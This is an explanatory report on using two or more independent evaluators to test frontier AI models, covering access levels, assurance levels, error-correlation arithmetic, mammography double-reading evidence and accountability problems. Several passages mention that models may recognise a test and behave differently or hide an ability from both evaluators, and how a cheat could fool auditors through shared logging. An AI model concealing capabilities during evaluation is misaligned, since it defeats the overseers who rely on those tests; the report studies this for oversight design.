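# Using two or more independent evaluators for frontier AI models, and who answers for the result

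## Outside evaluation of frontier models and the ways to use two evaluators

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Before release, developers test these models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, and for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or straying outside an assigned task. In outside evaluation, another organisation, called the evaluator, does part of that testing or examines the developer's safety practices. The evaluator provides assurance, which is justified confidence among people outside the developer that a safety claim is true.

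Those people mostly can't check for themselves, because much of the relevant information is confidential, some of it for good reason, and interpreting it takes expertise. They also can't simply take the developer's word, since the company that judges whether a model is safe to release also earns money by releasing it. Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that outside testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found before release and that developers then addressed.

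Developers have begun to bring in several evaluators at once. A second evaluator may catch what the first one missed. But each may also free-ride, doing less because it expects the other to find the problem, and if both get it wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible. Which of these happens depends a good deal on how the two divide the work.

### From an agreed scope to a published report

Suppose a developer claims that its new model is below a dangerous-capability threshold, the point at which the model could give an untrained person serious help towards a biological weapon. The developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards above this threshold. The developer asks an evaluator to check the claim.

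The developer and the evaluator first agree on which version of the model the evaluator will test, for which abilities, for how long, and what it may publish. There are no common rules for these agreements. Brundage and colleagues describe custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, some evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of "minimum operating conditions" with questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest.

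The evaluator then needs access, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. White-box access provides a full view of the internals and lets the evaluator train the model further. Even black-box testing can reveal more if the developer supplies a version without refusals, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens may otherwise appear unable to answer them.

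Information from the developer can matter as much to an outside evaluator as access to the model. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a pilot risk report by the developer Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

Evaluators usually have little time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and reduced the scope of its assessment, but ended up with four. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

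This is a particular problem for the threshold claim, because it is a claim that a capability is absent. A hurried test that fails to draw out a capability gives the same result as a thorough test of a model that lacks it. The first case is a false negative, and Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access would make false negatives rarer.

In the test, the evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. The evaluator then has to judge what the results mean for the threshold. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

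The final stage is the report. Developers want confidential material kept out of it, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing such material without the company's consent. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites. When they don't, readers may have to rely on the developer's system card, a document that accompanies a new model and often gives few details about how an evaluator reached its results.

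### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues define *evaluation* as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it, such as testing the model on biology tasks. *Verification* confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that the developer released the same version it tested. An *audit* uses non-public information to check the developer's claims or practices against a standard, and can draw on both evaluation and verification. For the threshold claim, an auditor might test the model, confirm what the developer said about its own tests, and check whether the developer followed its safety policy in reaching its conclusion. An evaluator that reports a low score on biology tasks has only tested the model, so the score doesn't justify as much confidence as an audit would.

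Auditors also differ in how much they take on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe the difference. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks. AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a more complete view of company-level risk. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Because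 the levels depend on access and on how little the auditor assumes, a second evaluator who accepts the same company statements as the first would not raise an audit from AAL-1 to AAL-2.

### Who the evaluators are, and who commissions them

Outside evaluators include nonprofits such as METR, companies such as Faculty, and government institutes such as AISI. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, works with Anthropic as an evaluator, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

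Developers commission METR and Faculty for this work in the sense that they choose the evaluators and give them access, though they don't necessarily pay them. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from some free use of the companies' products.

In May 2026 the US government announced that it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (CGTN, 2026). No developer commissioned that work, but access depends on agreements with the companies, which officials had renegotiated since the Biden administration. A government evaluator may therefore need a developer's cooperation too. Evaluators can often test products already on the market without such cooperation, but too late to catch problems before release.

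### Four arrangements for two evaluators

Now give the developer two evaluators, A and B, for its claim about the biological threshold.

In *parallel evaluation*, A and B examine the claim separately and each reports its own conclusion. If both find the model below the threshold, an outsider has two pieces of evidence for the developer's claim. If they disagree, the outsider learns that the claim is less secure than it sounded, but has little help in settling the disagreement because neither evaluator answers for the combined result. This is probably the most expensive arrangement for the developer, which has to provide staff and security measures for two evaluators.

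In a *joint evaluation*, A and B instead work as one team and issue one report. B's biologists might write the tasks while A's engineers work out how to get the model's best performance on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia or subcontracting for cases where no single organisation has all the expertise. Team members can resolve their disagreements by discussion before anyone outside sees the report. That may well produce a better answer than either organisation would reach alone, but it can also hide from the reader how close the decision was.

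Under a *split mandate*, each evaluator examines a different subject and answers only for that subject. A might test the model's knowledge of biology while B examines whether the developer ran its own tests as its policy requires. The threshold claim can be false even if both do good work and report it truthfully. For example, the released model might be able to search the web when the version A tested could not, and neither mandate covered the difference. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions like this, where someone judges a whole system by only part of it. One remedy is a *lead evaluator*, which coordinates the others and takes responsibility for the overall conclusion.

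B can review A's work without testing the model itself. It would read the report, ask for the underlying evidence, and judge whether the conclusion follows. METR has done this with a developer's report, and the method would be much the same for another evaluator's. In its review of the research-and-development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the framing. A review like this should cost less than a second round of testing, and it can expose a weak argument. But weak evidence for a claim does not show that the claim is false, and a reviewer who works only from A's data will inherit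 any mistakes in them.

### Independence from the developer and independence between evaluators

An evaluator is usually called independent if it is independent of the developer. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Existing evaluators are not completely separate from developers. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to enterprises. Some overlap may be unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the systems assurance consultancy Adelard,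 told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the industry.

The developer also chooses who examines it. Choosing evaluators, or which results to publish, to get a favourable verdict is called *evaluator shopping*. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to guard against this. They also call for mandatory disclosure of financial ties and for cooling-off periods when people move between the industry and audit roles.

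Evaluators A and B are independent of each other if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose both use the same biology questions, which measure textbook recall even though the threshold is about practical help. Both could then reach the same wrong answer, even if they are honest and owe the developer nothing. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that two evaluators both make because they rely on the same data, tools, methods or assumptions. A developer can also cause one, for instance by giving both evaluators the wrong version of the model.

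Evaluators can be independent of each other without being independent of the developer, and vice versa. A developer may commission two evaluators with different staff, tests and methods, but both need its goodwill to see its next model. Two government institutes with no ties to the developer could rely on a single test suite. However, if both evaluators are inclined to give the developer the benefit of the doubt, different test methods will not remove that shared inclination, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

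### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. This is *embedded evaluation*, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to some of its internal systems. Amodei wanted every frontier company to do it. The outsiders would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

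On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a board committee to oversee all of this and receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Legislation may follow. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with testing and auditing as one principle and embedded evaluators as another.

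One evaluator satisfies the wording of the accord. By 15 October, Anthropic was already working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and Reuters reported that their terms differed in access and publication rights. The auditor clause contains no rule for how several evaluators should divide the work, or for who answers for the overall conclusion when each has examined a part. The evaluators' reports go to a committee of the developer's own board. If every company settles these matters for itself, the likely result is *fragmentation*, a market of many evaluators with different methods, access and contract terms, and no common standard.

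## The case for two evaluators checking the same claim

Suppose the developer's claim that its model is below the biological threshold is false, and evaluator A misses this because its biologists wrote tasks that didn't bring out what the model can do. If evaluator B tests the same claim separately, it may catch the error.

Parallel evaluation also offers some protection against a bad evaluator. Evaluator A might be incompetent, or *captured*, meaning so influenced by the developer that it won't report what it finds. Outsiders would struggle to detect either problem from A's report alone, but they could compare that report with B's. Even when both evaluators are honest and competent, a disagreement between them is a sign to outsiders that the result is fragile.

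How much all this is worth depends on how often A and B fail together, and on what happens when they disagree.

### The chance that both miss a flaw

Suppose, for simplicity, that evaluators A and B have the same chance p of finding a real flaw. Each then misses it with probability 1−p. If their misses are independent, so that B is equally likely to miss the flaw whether or not A does, both miss it with probability (1−p)². With p = 0.7, adding the second evaluator cuts the chance of an undetected flaw from 30% to 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

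Independence is a generous assumption, however. If A missed the flaw, B probably has a higher than usual chance of missing it too. The correlation between their results, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. To see how it enters the calculation, score each evaluator 1 for a miss and 0 for a find. The chance that both score 1 is the product of their separate chances plus the covariance of the two scores. The covariance is ρ multiplied by both standard deviations. Each standard deviation is the square root of p(1−p), so the covariance comes to ρp(1−p), and the chance that both miss is

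(1−p)² + ρp(1−p).

If A and B each have a probability p = 0.7 of succeeding, the probability that both miss is 0.09 when their results are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 0.195 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.30 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1 they always succeed or fail together, so hiring the second evaluator doesn't lower the miss rate.

The formula also shows that a weaker evaluator can be the better choice for B. If B is as good as A but ρ is 0.5, the pair misses 19.5% of flaws. If B finds only half of all flaws but its misses are independent of A's, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%.

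Some correlation will remain even if A and B share no staff, data or tools, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, and each evaluator finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard, and each finds 50%. On average p is still 0.7, but both evaluators miss 1% of the easy flaws and 25% of the hard ones. That makes 13% overall instead of 9%, and ρ is about 0.2. Evaluators with opposite strengths could do better, and ρ can even be negative if B is good at exactly the tasks A is bad at. For real AI evaluators, ρ has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula.

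### When the evaluators disagree

Finding a flaw helps only if somebody acts on it, and two evaluators may disagree, so there needs to be a rule for combining their verdicts. The choice of rule matters a lot because evaluators also raise false alarms. Suppose each evaluator wrongly objects to 10% of sound claims, p is 0.7 as before, and all errors are independent.

| Rule | False claims caught | Sound claims wrongly blocked |
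|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 70% | 10% |
| Either of two can block | 91% | 19% |
| Both must object | 49% | 1% |
| A third evaluator settles disagreements | 78% | 3% |

The "either can block" rule catches the most false claims but nearly doubles the false alarms compared with a single evaluator. It makes sense when a missed flaw would be far worse than a needless delay, which is plausible for biological weapons. The "both must object" rule almost eliminates false alarms but catches fewer false claims than a single evaluator. Using an equally good third evaluator to settle disagreements catches more false claims than a single evaluator and raises fewer false alarms. The results of the two-evaluator rules become more similar as the correlation between the evaluators increases. At ρ = 0.5, "either can block" catches about 80% of false claims and "both must object" about 60%, and at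 ρ = 1 both rules give the same results as one evaluator.

A developer can end up with the worst of these rules without announcing it. If it commissions two evaluators and publishes a favourable report whenever it has one, the public will hear of a flaw only when both evaluators find it. The developer can advertise two outside evaluations while the public hears of 49% of the flaws instead of 70%. The case for parallel evaluation therefore depends on publishing both reports. Evaluators today generally can't block a release, and the board committee that receives their reports under the White House accord can apply whichever rule it likes. Outsiders who see neither report won't know which rule it used.

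If both reports are public, outsiders can draw their own conclusions, and a disagreement between the evaluators becomes useful. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer's claim is false. With the same error rates, one favourable report should lower this to about 8%, and two independent favourable reports should lower it to about 3%. But if one report is favourable and the other is not, it should rise to about 37%. An outsider who saw only the favourable report would be badly overconfident in the claim.

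### Several teams at the higher assurance levels

Protection against a bad evaluator also depends on the rule for combining the two verdicts. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 10% chance of being captured, so the chance that both are captured is 1%. One honest evaluator is enough to raise the alarm if either can block, but if both must object, a captured evaluator can suppress everything the other finds.

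Brundage and colleagues build this kind of protection into the upper half of their scale of AI assurance levels (AALs). At AAL-1, a single organisation or a small team does the audit. At AAL-3, where auditors try to detect most concealment by the company, Brundage and colleagues call for multiple accredited auditors who stay for several years. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself, and the company being audited must not pay the auditors. The audit's conclusion still assumes, among other things, that "at least one auditor is honest and competent".

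Assuming that at least one auditor is honest means trusting that auditor completely when there is only one. The assumption is easier to accept with three or four, especially if the company doesn't pay them, since a client that paid them all could influence them all. But it helps only if the honest auditor examines the same things as the dishonest one. AAL-3 allows a lead auditor to subcontract specialised teams, and if each team covers a separate subject, a captured team can hide a problem that no honest team will look for. AAL-3 therefore supports parallel evaluation only to the extent that the auditors' work overlaps.

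AAL-4 comes closer to strict parallel evaluation. It calls for several independently selected audit teams with full access to the organisation, and for verification by teams with "no shared dependencies". Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the US and China on AI safety standards, where each side has to assume that the other may cheat and has the resources to do it well. Ordinary independence isn't enough against such a cheat, because if two teams rely on the same logging system, whoever tampers with it deceives both. In the formula, the cheat can push ρ to 1 by attacking whatever the teams have in common. If they have nothing in common, the cheat has to deceive each team separately. Independent selection helps for a similar reason, because a company that picks both teams can pick two with the same blind spot.

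Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment begins soon, though they call both dates uncertain. For the nearer term, they say that a broad pool of qualified auditors allows for different methods and makes a single point of failure less likely.

### Double reading of mammograms

Breast cancer screening has tested these rules on a very large scale. A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *double reading*, two radiologists look at the same images. Some programmes recall the woman if either radiologist wants to. Others use *arbitration*, in which a third reader or a discussion settles disagreements. Biopsies and later diagnoses then show who was right, evidence that dangerous-capability evaluations usually lack.

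*Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) combined seventeen studies that compared double with single reading. Double reading generally found more cancers but also led to more recalls. With arbitration, it found more cancers and led to fewer recalls. A related analysis of fifteen studies, *Modelling the Impact of Computer Aided Detection and Double Reading* (Taylor and Potts, 2008), estimated odds ratios for double reading with arbitration of 1.08 for detection (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.15) and 0.94 for recall (0.92 to 0.96). Because both events are uncommon, roughly 8% more cancers were found and 6% fewer women were recalled. The effect on recall varied considerably between studies, but its direction matches the arithmetic above, in which only the rule with a third evaluator improves on both counts.

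A much larger set of data from England shows the same pattern. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used a year of routine records on 805,206 women from 33 screening centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. Recalling everyone either reader picked out would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%. The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had spotted. They therefore found more cancers than the first readers had spotted, and recalled some 5,400 fewer women than the first readers wanted to.

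The additional cancers were less serious on average, though. The invasive ones were smaller (14.2 mm against 16.7 mm) and likely to be lower grade, and more of the 627 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Some tumours like these would never have harmed the patient. If this carries over to AI, a second evaluator may increase the number of flaws found more than it improves safety.

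Without arbitration, the trade-off looks worse. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands, where either reader could have a woman recalled. The second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recall from 3.0% to 3.6%. This meant 82 more cancers detected and 530 more false alarms. The second reader therefore added more than six false alarms for each additional cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer found by the first reader.

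The Dutch figures also give a rough estimate of ρ. Besides the 698 cancers that the two readers found, there were 162 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If all of these count as misses, the first reader found 72% of the cancers and both readers missed 19%. ρ is then about 0.5, assuming the two readers were equally good. But many interval cancers probably could not have been seen at screening. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites reviews in which only 20–25% were visible on the earlier mammogram, even to reviewers who knew about the later diagnosis. If a quarter of the 162 were real misses, ρ falls to about 0.2. Either way, two trained radiologists looking at the same image share a fair number of their errors.

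This suggests using a second reader of a different kind, as a Swedish trial did. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without access to one another's verdicts. If any of the three flagged a case as suspicious, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out how each combination of readers would have performed.

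| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled after discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

A radiologist and the AI flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, but after the discussion this pairing had found more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women. Dembrower and colleagues think the AI and the radiologists flagged somewhat different image features as suspicious. The review *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of double reading* had already suggested that a second reader could help most when the two readers have different strengths and weaknesses.

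In the table, the AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half as many recalls. In the formula's terms, a high p can make up for having only one reader. The comparison is somewhat rough, because the trial didn't verify which women with a negative result had cancer, and radiologists still discussed every case that the AI flagged. In an older English trial, one reader with a computer aid also found about as many cancers as two readers. According to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, the rates were 7.02 and 7.06 per 1,000 women, which is no significant difference. But the single reader recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for the pair.

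Disagreement between readers is also informative. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer* cites two studies of women whom one reader had flagged but who were cleared after the readers discussed their cases. These women later had more interval cancers than women whom both readers had cleared from the start. So a case that one reader flagged deserves more suspicion than one that nobody did, even if the arbitrator sides with the favourable verdict. *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* (Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, 2024) examined disagreements in one Scottish breast unit. The readers disagreed on 0.7% of mammograms in a year with an experienced team, and on 2.5% in a later year with less experienced readers. Frequent disagreement may therefore also reflect the evaluators' experience.

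### How far the comparison holds

Cancer screening supports the general claim that a second examiner finds things the first one missed, even when both are well trained and look at the same evidence. It also supports the claim that the result depends on how disagreements are settled. But an 8% rise in detection reflects radiologists' skill and how hard tumours are to spot, so there is no reason to expect the same figure when biologists test a language model.

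The most important practical difference is probably that parallel evaluation of AI models usually has no arbitrator. In the English figures, double reading is attractive because of arbitration. When A and B publish opposite conclusions about a biological threshold, no third evaluator decides between them, and no later test shows who was right, as a biopsy can. An arbitrator for AI would also have a harder job than a radiologist rereading an image, because A and B may have tested different versions of the model with different tasks. Their disagreement might therefore come from the test conditions rather than from either evaluator's judgment.

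AI evaluation also differs from cancer screening in its incentives, because developers choose their evaluators. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which a tumour can't do. If a model hides an ability in both evaluations, both evaluators will miss it, so their errors are likely to be more correlated than any in the screening data.

One lesson that seems to carry over fairly directly is that evaluators shouldn't see each other's results too early. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that readers who don't know their colleague's verdict detect more cancers and recall more women than those who do. However, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that the latest European guidelines no longer recommend withholding the first reader's verdict from the second, except in research. For AI, A and B could each put their conclusions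 in writing before reading the other's report. They could still discuss their differences afterwards, and anyone reading the reports could see whether either had changed their mind.

In the Dutch study, Coolen and colleagues also warn that they can't be sure radiologists would read the same way without a second reader as a safety net. If each reader is a little less careful because a colleague will look too, p falls, and comparing the first reader with the pair exaggerates what the pair adds.

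### What a second evaluator costs

The obvious objection to using two evaluators is the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000–$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit around $1 million or more. Continuous audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. At these prices, two separate AAL-1 audits of the same claim would cost $600,000–$1.2 million, close to the price of a single AAL-2 audit.

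Sometimes the developer should pay for one deeper audit instead of a second evaluator. Two AAL-1 audits would both rely on the company's statements, so ρ is close to 1 for a flaw that a false statement conceals. An AAL-2 auditor spends months on the audit, repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the released model is the one it examined. If the worry is that the developer was careless or selective, one AAL-2 audit is a better use of a million dollars than two AAL-1 audits. A second evaluator with different methods is probably worth more when the worry is that the first may lack the skill to draw out the model's abilities.

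For the most serious claims, the price of a second evaluator looks modest. If there is a 5% chance that the developer's claim is false, with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the second evaluator will catch a flaw that the first one missed in about one case out of 190. At $500,000 per evaluation, each additional flaw caught costs about $95 million. That is far too much to spend on a fault that makes a chatbot rude, but it is much easier to justify for a model that would otherwise go on sale able to give an untrained person serious help towards a biological weapon. The figure rises to about $480 million at ρ = 0.9, and it leaves out the developer's staff time and the cost of false alarms.

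Screening programmes have also debated whether a second reader is worth the money. Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, used Spanish data on 28,636 women. According to Coolen and colleagues, the study found no significant rise in detection and concluded that double reading was not cost-effective. Coolen and colleagues doubted that the Netherlands would save much by dropping the second reader, because radiologists accounted for less than 10% of the €66 cost of each examination. The value of a second look depends on what it finds and on how its cost compares with everything else that depends on it.

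Another option is to use a second examiner only where it is most likely to help. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested a version of this in a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. They compared standard double reading with a system in which an AI sent each examination to either one or two radiologists. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group (its sensitivity), against 73.8% with standard double reading. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (the specificity), and radiologists had less reading to do in the AI-supported group. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from sending the second reader to the right cases.

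A developer could follow the same principle by hiring one evaluator for most claims and two for claims where the first result is close to the threshold or a mistake would do the most harm. This would save money and the time of scarce experts. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and a team that repeats another team's work on one model has less time for a model that nobody outside the developer has tested.

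## The case that a second evaluator weakens responsibility

The calculations in favour of parallel evaluation gave each evaluator a 70% chance of finding a flaw, whether it worked alone or alongside another. But people may work differently when they know somebody else is checking the same thing. If evaluator A alone vouches for the developer's claim about the biological threshold and the claim turns out to be false, everybody knows who got it wrong. If A and B both vouched for it, each can blame the other. An evaluator that expects this has less reason to be careful.

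### What it means for an evaluator to be accountable

An evaluator can be accountable in at least three senses. It may have to explain to a regulator or another researcher why its test results led it to judge a model "below the threshold". It may be identifiable as the author of the judgement, so that outsiders know whom to ask. And it may face consequences if the judgement was wrong, such as a damaged reputation, lost work or a lawsuit. An evaluator can be accountable in one sense but not another. For example, it might sign its report but refuse all questions, or explain its reasoning at length but face no consequences because its mistakes never come to light.

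A second evaluator can make explanations worse. Suppose someone asks A why it never tested the model with web search. A would have to defend that choice if it worked alone, but if B is checking the same claim, A can reply that it expected B to cover web search, and B may have expected the same of A. In a joint evaluation, the conclusion may be a compromise between a team that thought the model was close to the threshold and a team that thought it was far below. Neither team can give good reasons for a conclusion it wouldn't have reached on its own.

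In a joint evaluation, outsiders who see two names on one report also can't tell which evaluator wrote the tasks that missed a flaw. Parallel evaluation should make this clearer, but only if outsiders see both reports. If they see only a sentence in the developer's system card about what "external evaluators" found, they can't tell which evaluator found what.

An evaluator can also face milder consequences for a mistake when a second evaluator has made the same one. A single evaluator that cleared a dangerous model looks careless, but when two have cleared it, the flaw looks hard to find, and each evaluator's mistake helps to excuse the other's. According to McCombs School of Business' *For Divided Audit Disclosure, Benefits Can Outweigh Risks*, splitting responsibility for an audit can protect accounting firms against lawsuits, though it also makes clients more likely to fire them.

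B can also make A more accountable, because B is one of the few outsiders who know enough to ask an evaluator difficult questions. For example, METR criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report, and most readers of the report could not have raised that kind of objection. A has more to explain when B acts as its critic, and probably less when B is its partner.

### The problem of many hands

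Blame is hard to assign when many people contribute to a decision. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result.

Thompson thought that the two usual solutions distort the idea of responsibility. Under the hierarchical solution, whoever is in charge takes the blame. A coordinator of evaluators would then be responsible even for a mistake they had no way of noticing. Under the collective solution, the whole group takes the blame. If A and B are equally to blame for everything in a joint report, the team that did good work suffers as much as the team that didn't, and nobody learns which team should change its methods.

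Thompson preferred to judge each person's responsibility individually, using what he called causal and volitional criteria. These are, roughly, whether the person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether the person acted knowingly and freely. Each criterion allows a different kind of excuse, and a second evaluator can make both kinds easier to use.

Whether the causal excuse works depends on the rule for combining the two verdicts. Suppose A and B both miss a flaw. If either could have blocked the release alone, each one's failure made a difference, because finding the flaw would have stopped the release. But if blocking it required both to object, each can truthfully say that its own failure changed nothing, since the developer would have gone ahead on the strength of the other's favourable report. Each then has a decent excuse for the release of the flawed model. A developer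 that publishes only favourable reports gives its evaluators the same excuse.

The volitional excuse is that the evaluator didn't know, or had no choice. An evaluator working alone can already say that the developer gave it only four days. If a second evaluator is assessing the same claim, the first can also say that it reasonably believed the second was looking into the matter.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that it is too quick to conclude from cases of joint action that individual responsibility falls short in principle. Their reply seems right for two evaluators that keep separate records, because an investigator could work out what each one tested, found, and had agreed to cover. Even if A's miss made no difference to the release, A still has to answer for the quality of its own report. The excuses are harder to check when the evaluators worked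 as one team and kept one set of notes.

### Nuclear guards and the limits of redundancy

A second evaluator may also change how everyone behaves before anything goes wrong. Scott Sagan made this argument about nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Adding guards is a form of *redundancy*, which means giving a job to more people or components than it needs so that one failure does no harm. Sagan warned that additional guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

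He gave three reasons, which *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists as "common-mode error", "social shirking" and "overcompensation". A common-mode error is a single failure that defeats all the guards at once. For evaluators, the obvious example is an error they share, but a second evaluator can also add a new danger if both need a version of the model without refusals, because twice as many organisations can then leak it or have it stolen.

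Shirking is another name for free-riding. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports a calculation by Sagan in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The same pattern appears if we assume that a person working alone catches 90% of problems and that each additional person lowers everyone's individual rate by 15% of that original figure. Two people then catch 94.5%, three catch 94.9%, four catch 93.5% and five catch 89.3%.

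On these numbers, shirking is a much stronger argument against adding a fifth evaluator than against adding a second. If A alone would find 70% of flaws and the two evaluators' misses are independent, both evaluators' detection rates have to fall to about 45% before the pair does no better than A alone. If their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.5, a fall to 58% is enough.

Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the system seems safer. Here the developer would probably be the one taking them. It might cut its own testing or release a more doubtful model because two outside evaluators will examine it. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the developer's added confidence would cancel the second evaluator's entire benefit if it raised the share of the developer's models that are flawed from 5% to 7.7%.

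Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas by adding guards to a simulated security system, and the results supported two of the three. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought the issues Sagan raised apply to virtually any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Bunn considered it a mistake to treat people like spare parts that don't affect one another's performance. Anyone who multiplies two evaluators' miss rates to estimate how often both will miss a problem is treating them this way.

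### Free-riding in joint audits

Accounting theorists have worked out the shirking argument in more detail. In a *joint audit*, two firms audit a company's accounts separately but sign a common report. France has required public companies to have joint audits since 1966, while Denmark abolished a similar rule in 2005 after 75 years. The usual argument for joint audits is that two pieces of evidence are at least as good as one, because an auditor can ignore the second if it is useless.

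Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, object that this takes the first piece of evidence for granted, because each firm can save money by free-riding on the other. In their mathematical model, a big audit firm can make its evidence more precise at a lower additional cost than a small one can. The big firm also bears a larger share of the losses if the accounts turn out to be wrong, because it has more reputation to lose and is a better target for lawsuits.

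Two big firms then produce evidence exactly as precise as one would, for a lower fee. A big firm paired with a small one produces less precise evidence than the big firm alone. The pair may also charge less if the small firm's technology is nearly as good and the big firm bears most of the losses. These results leave out the fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could make joint audits more expensive than single ones.

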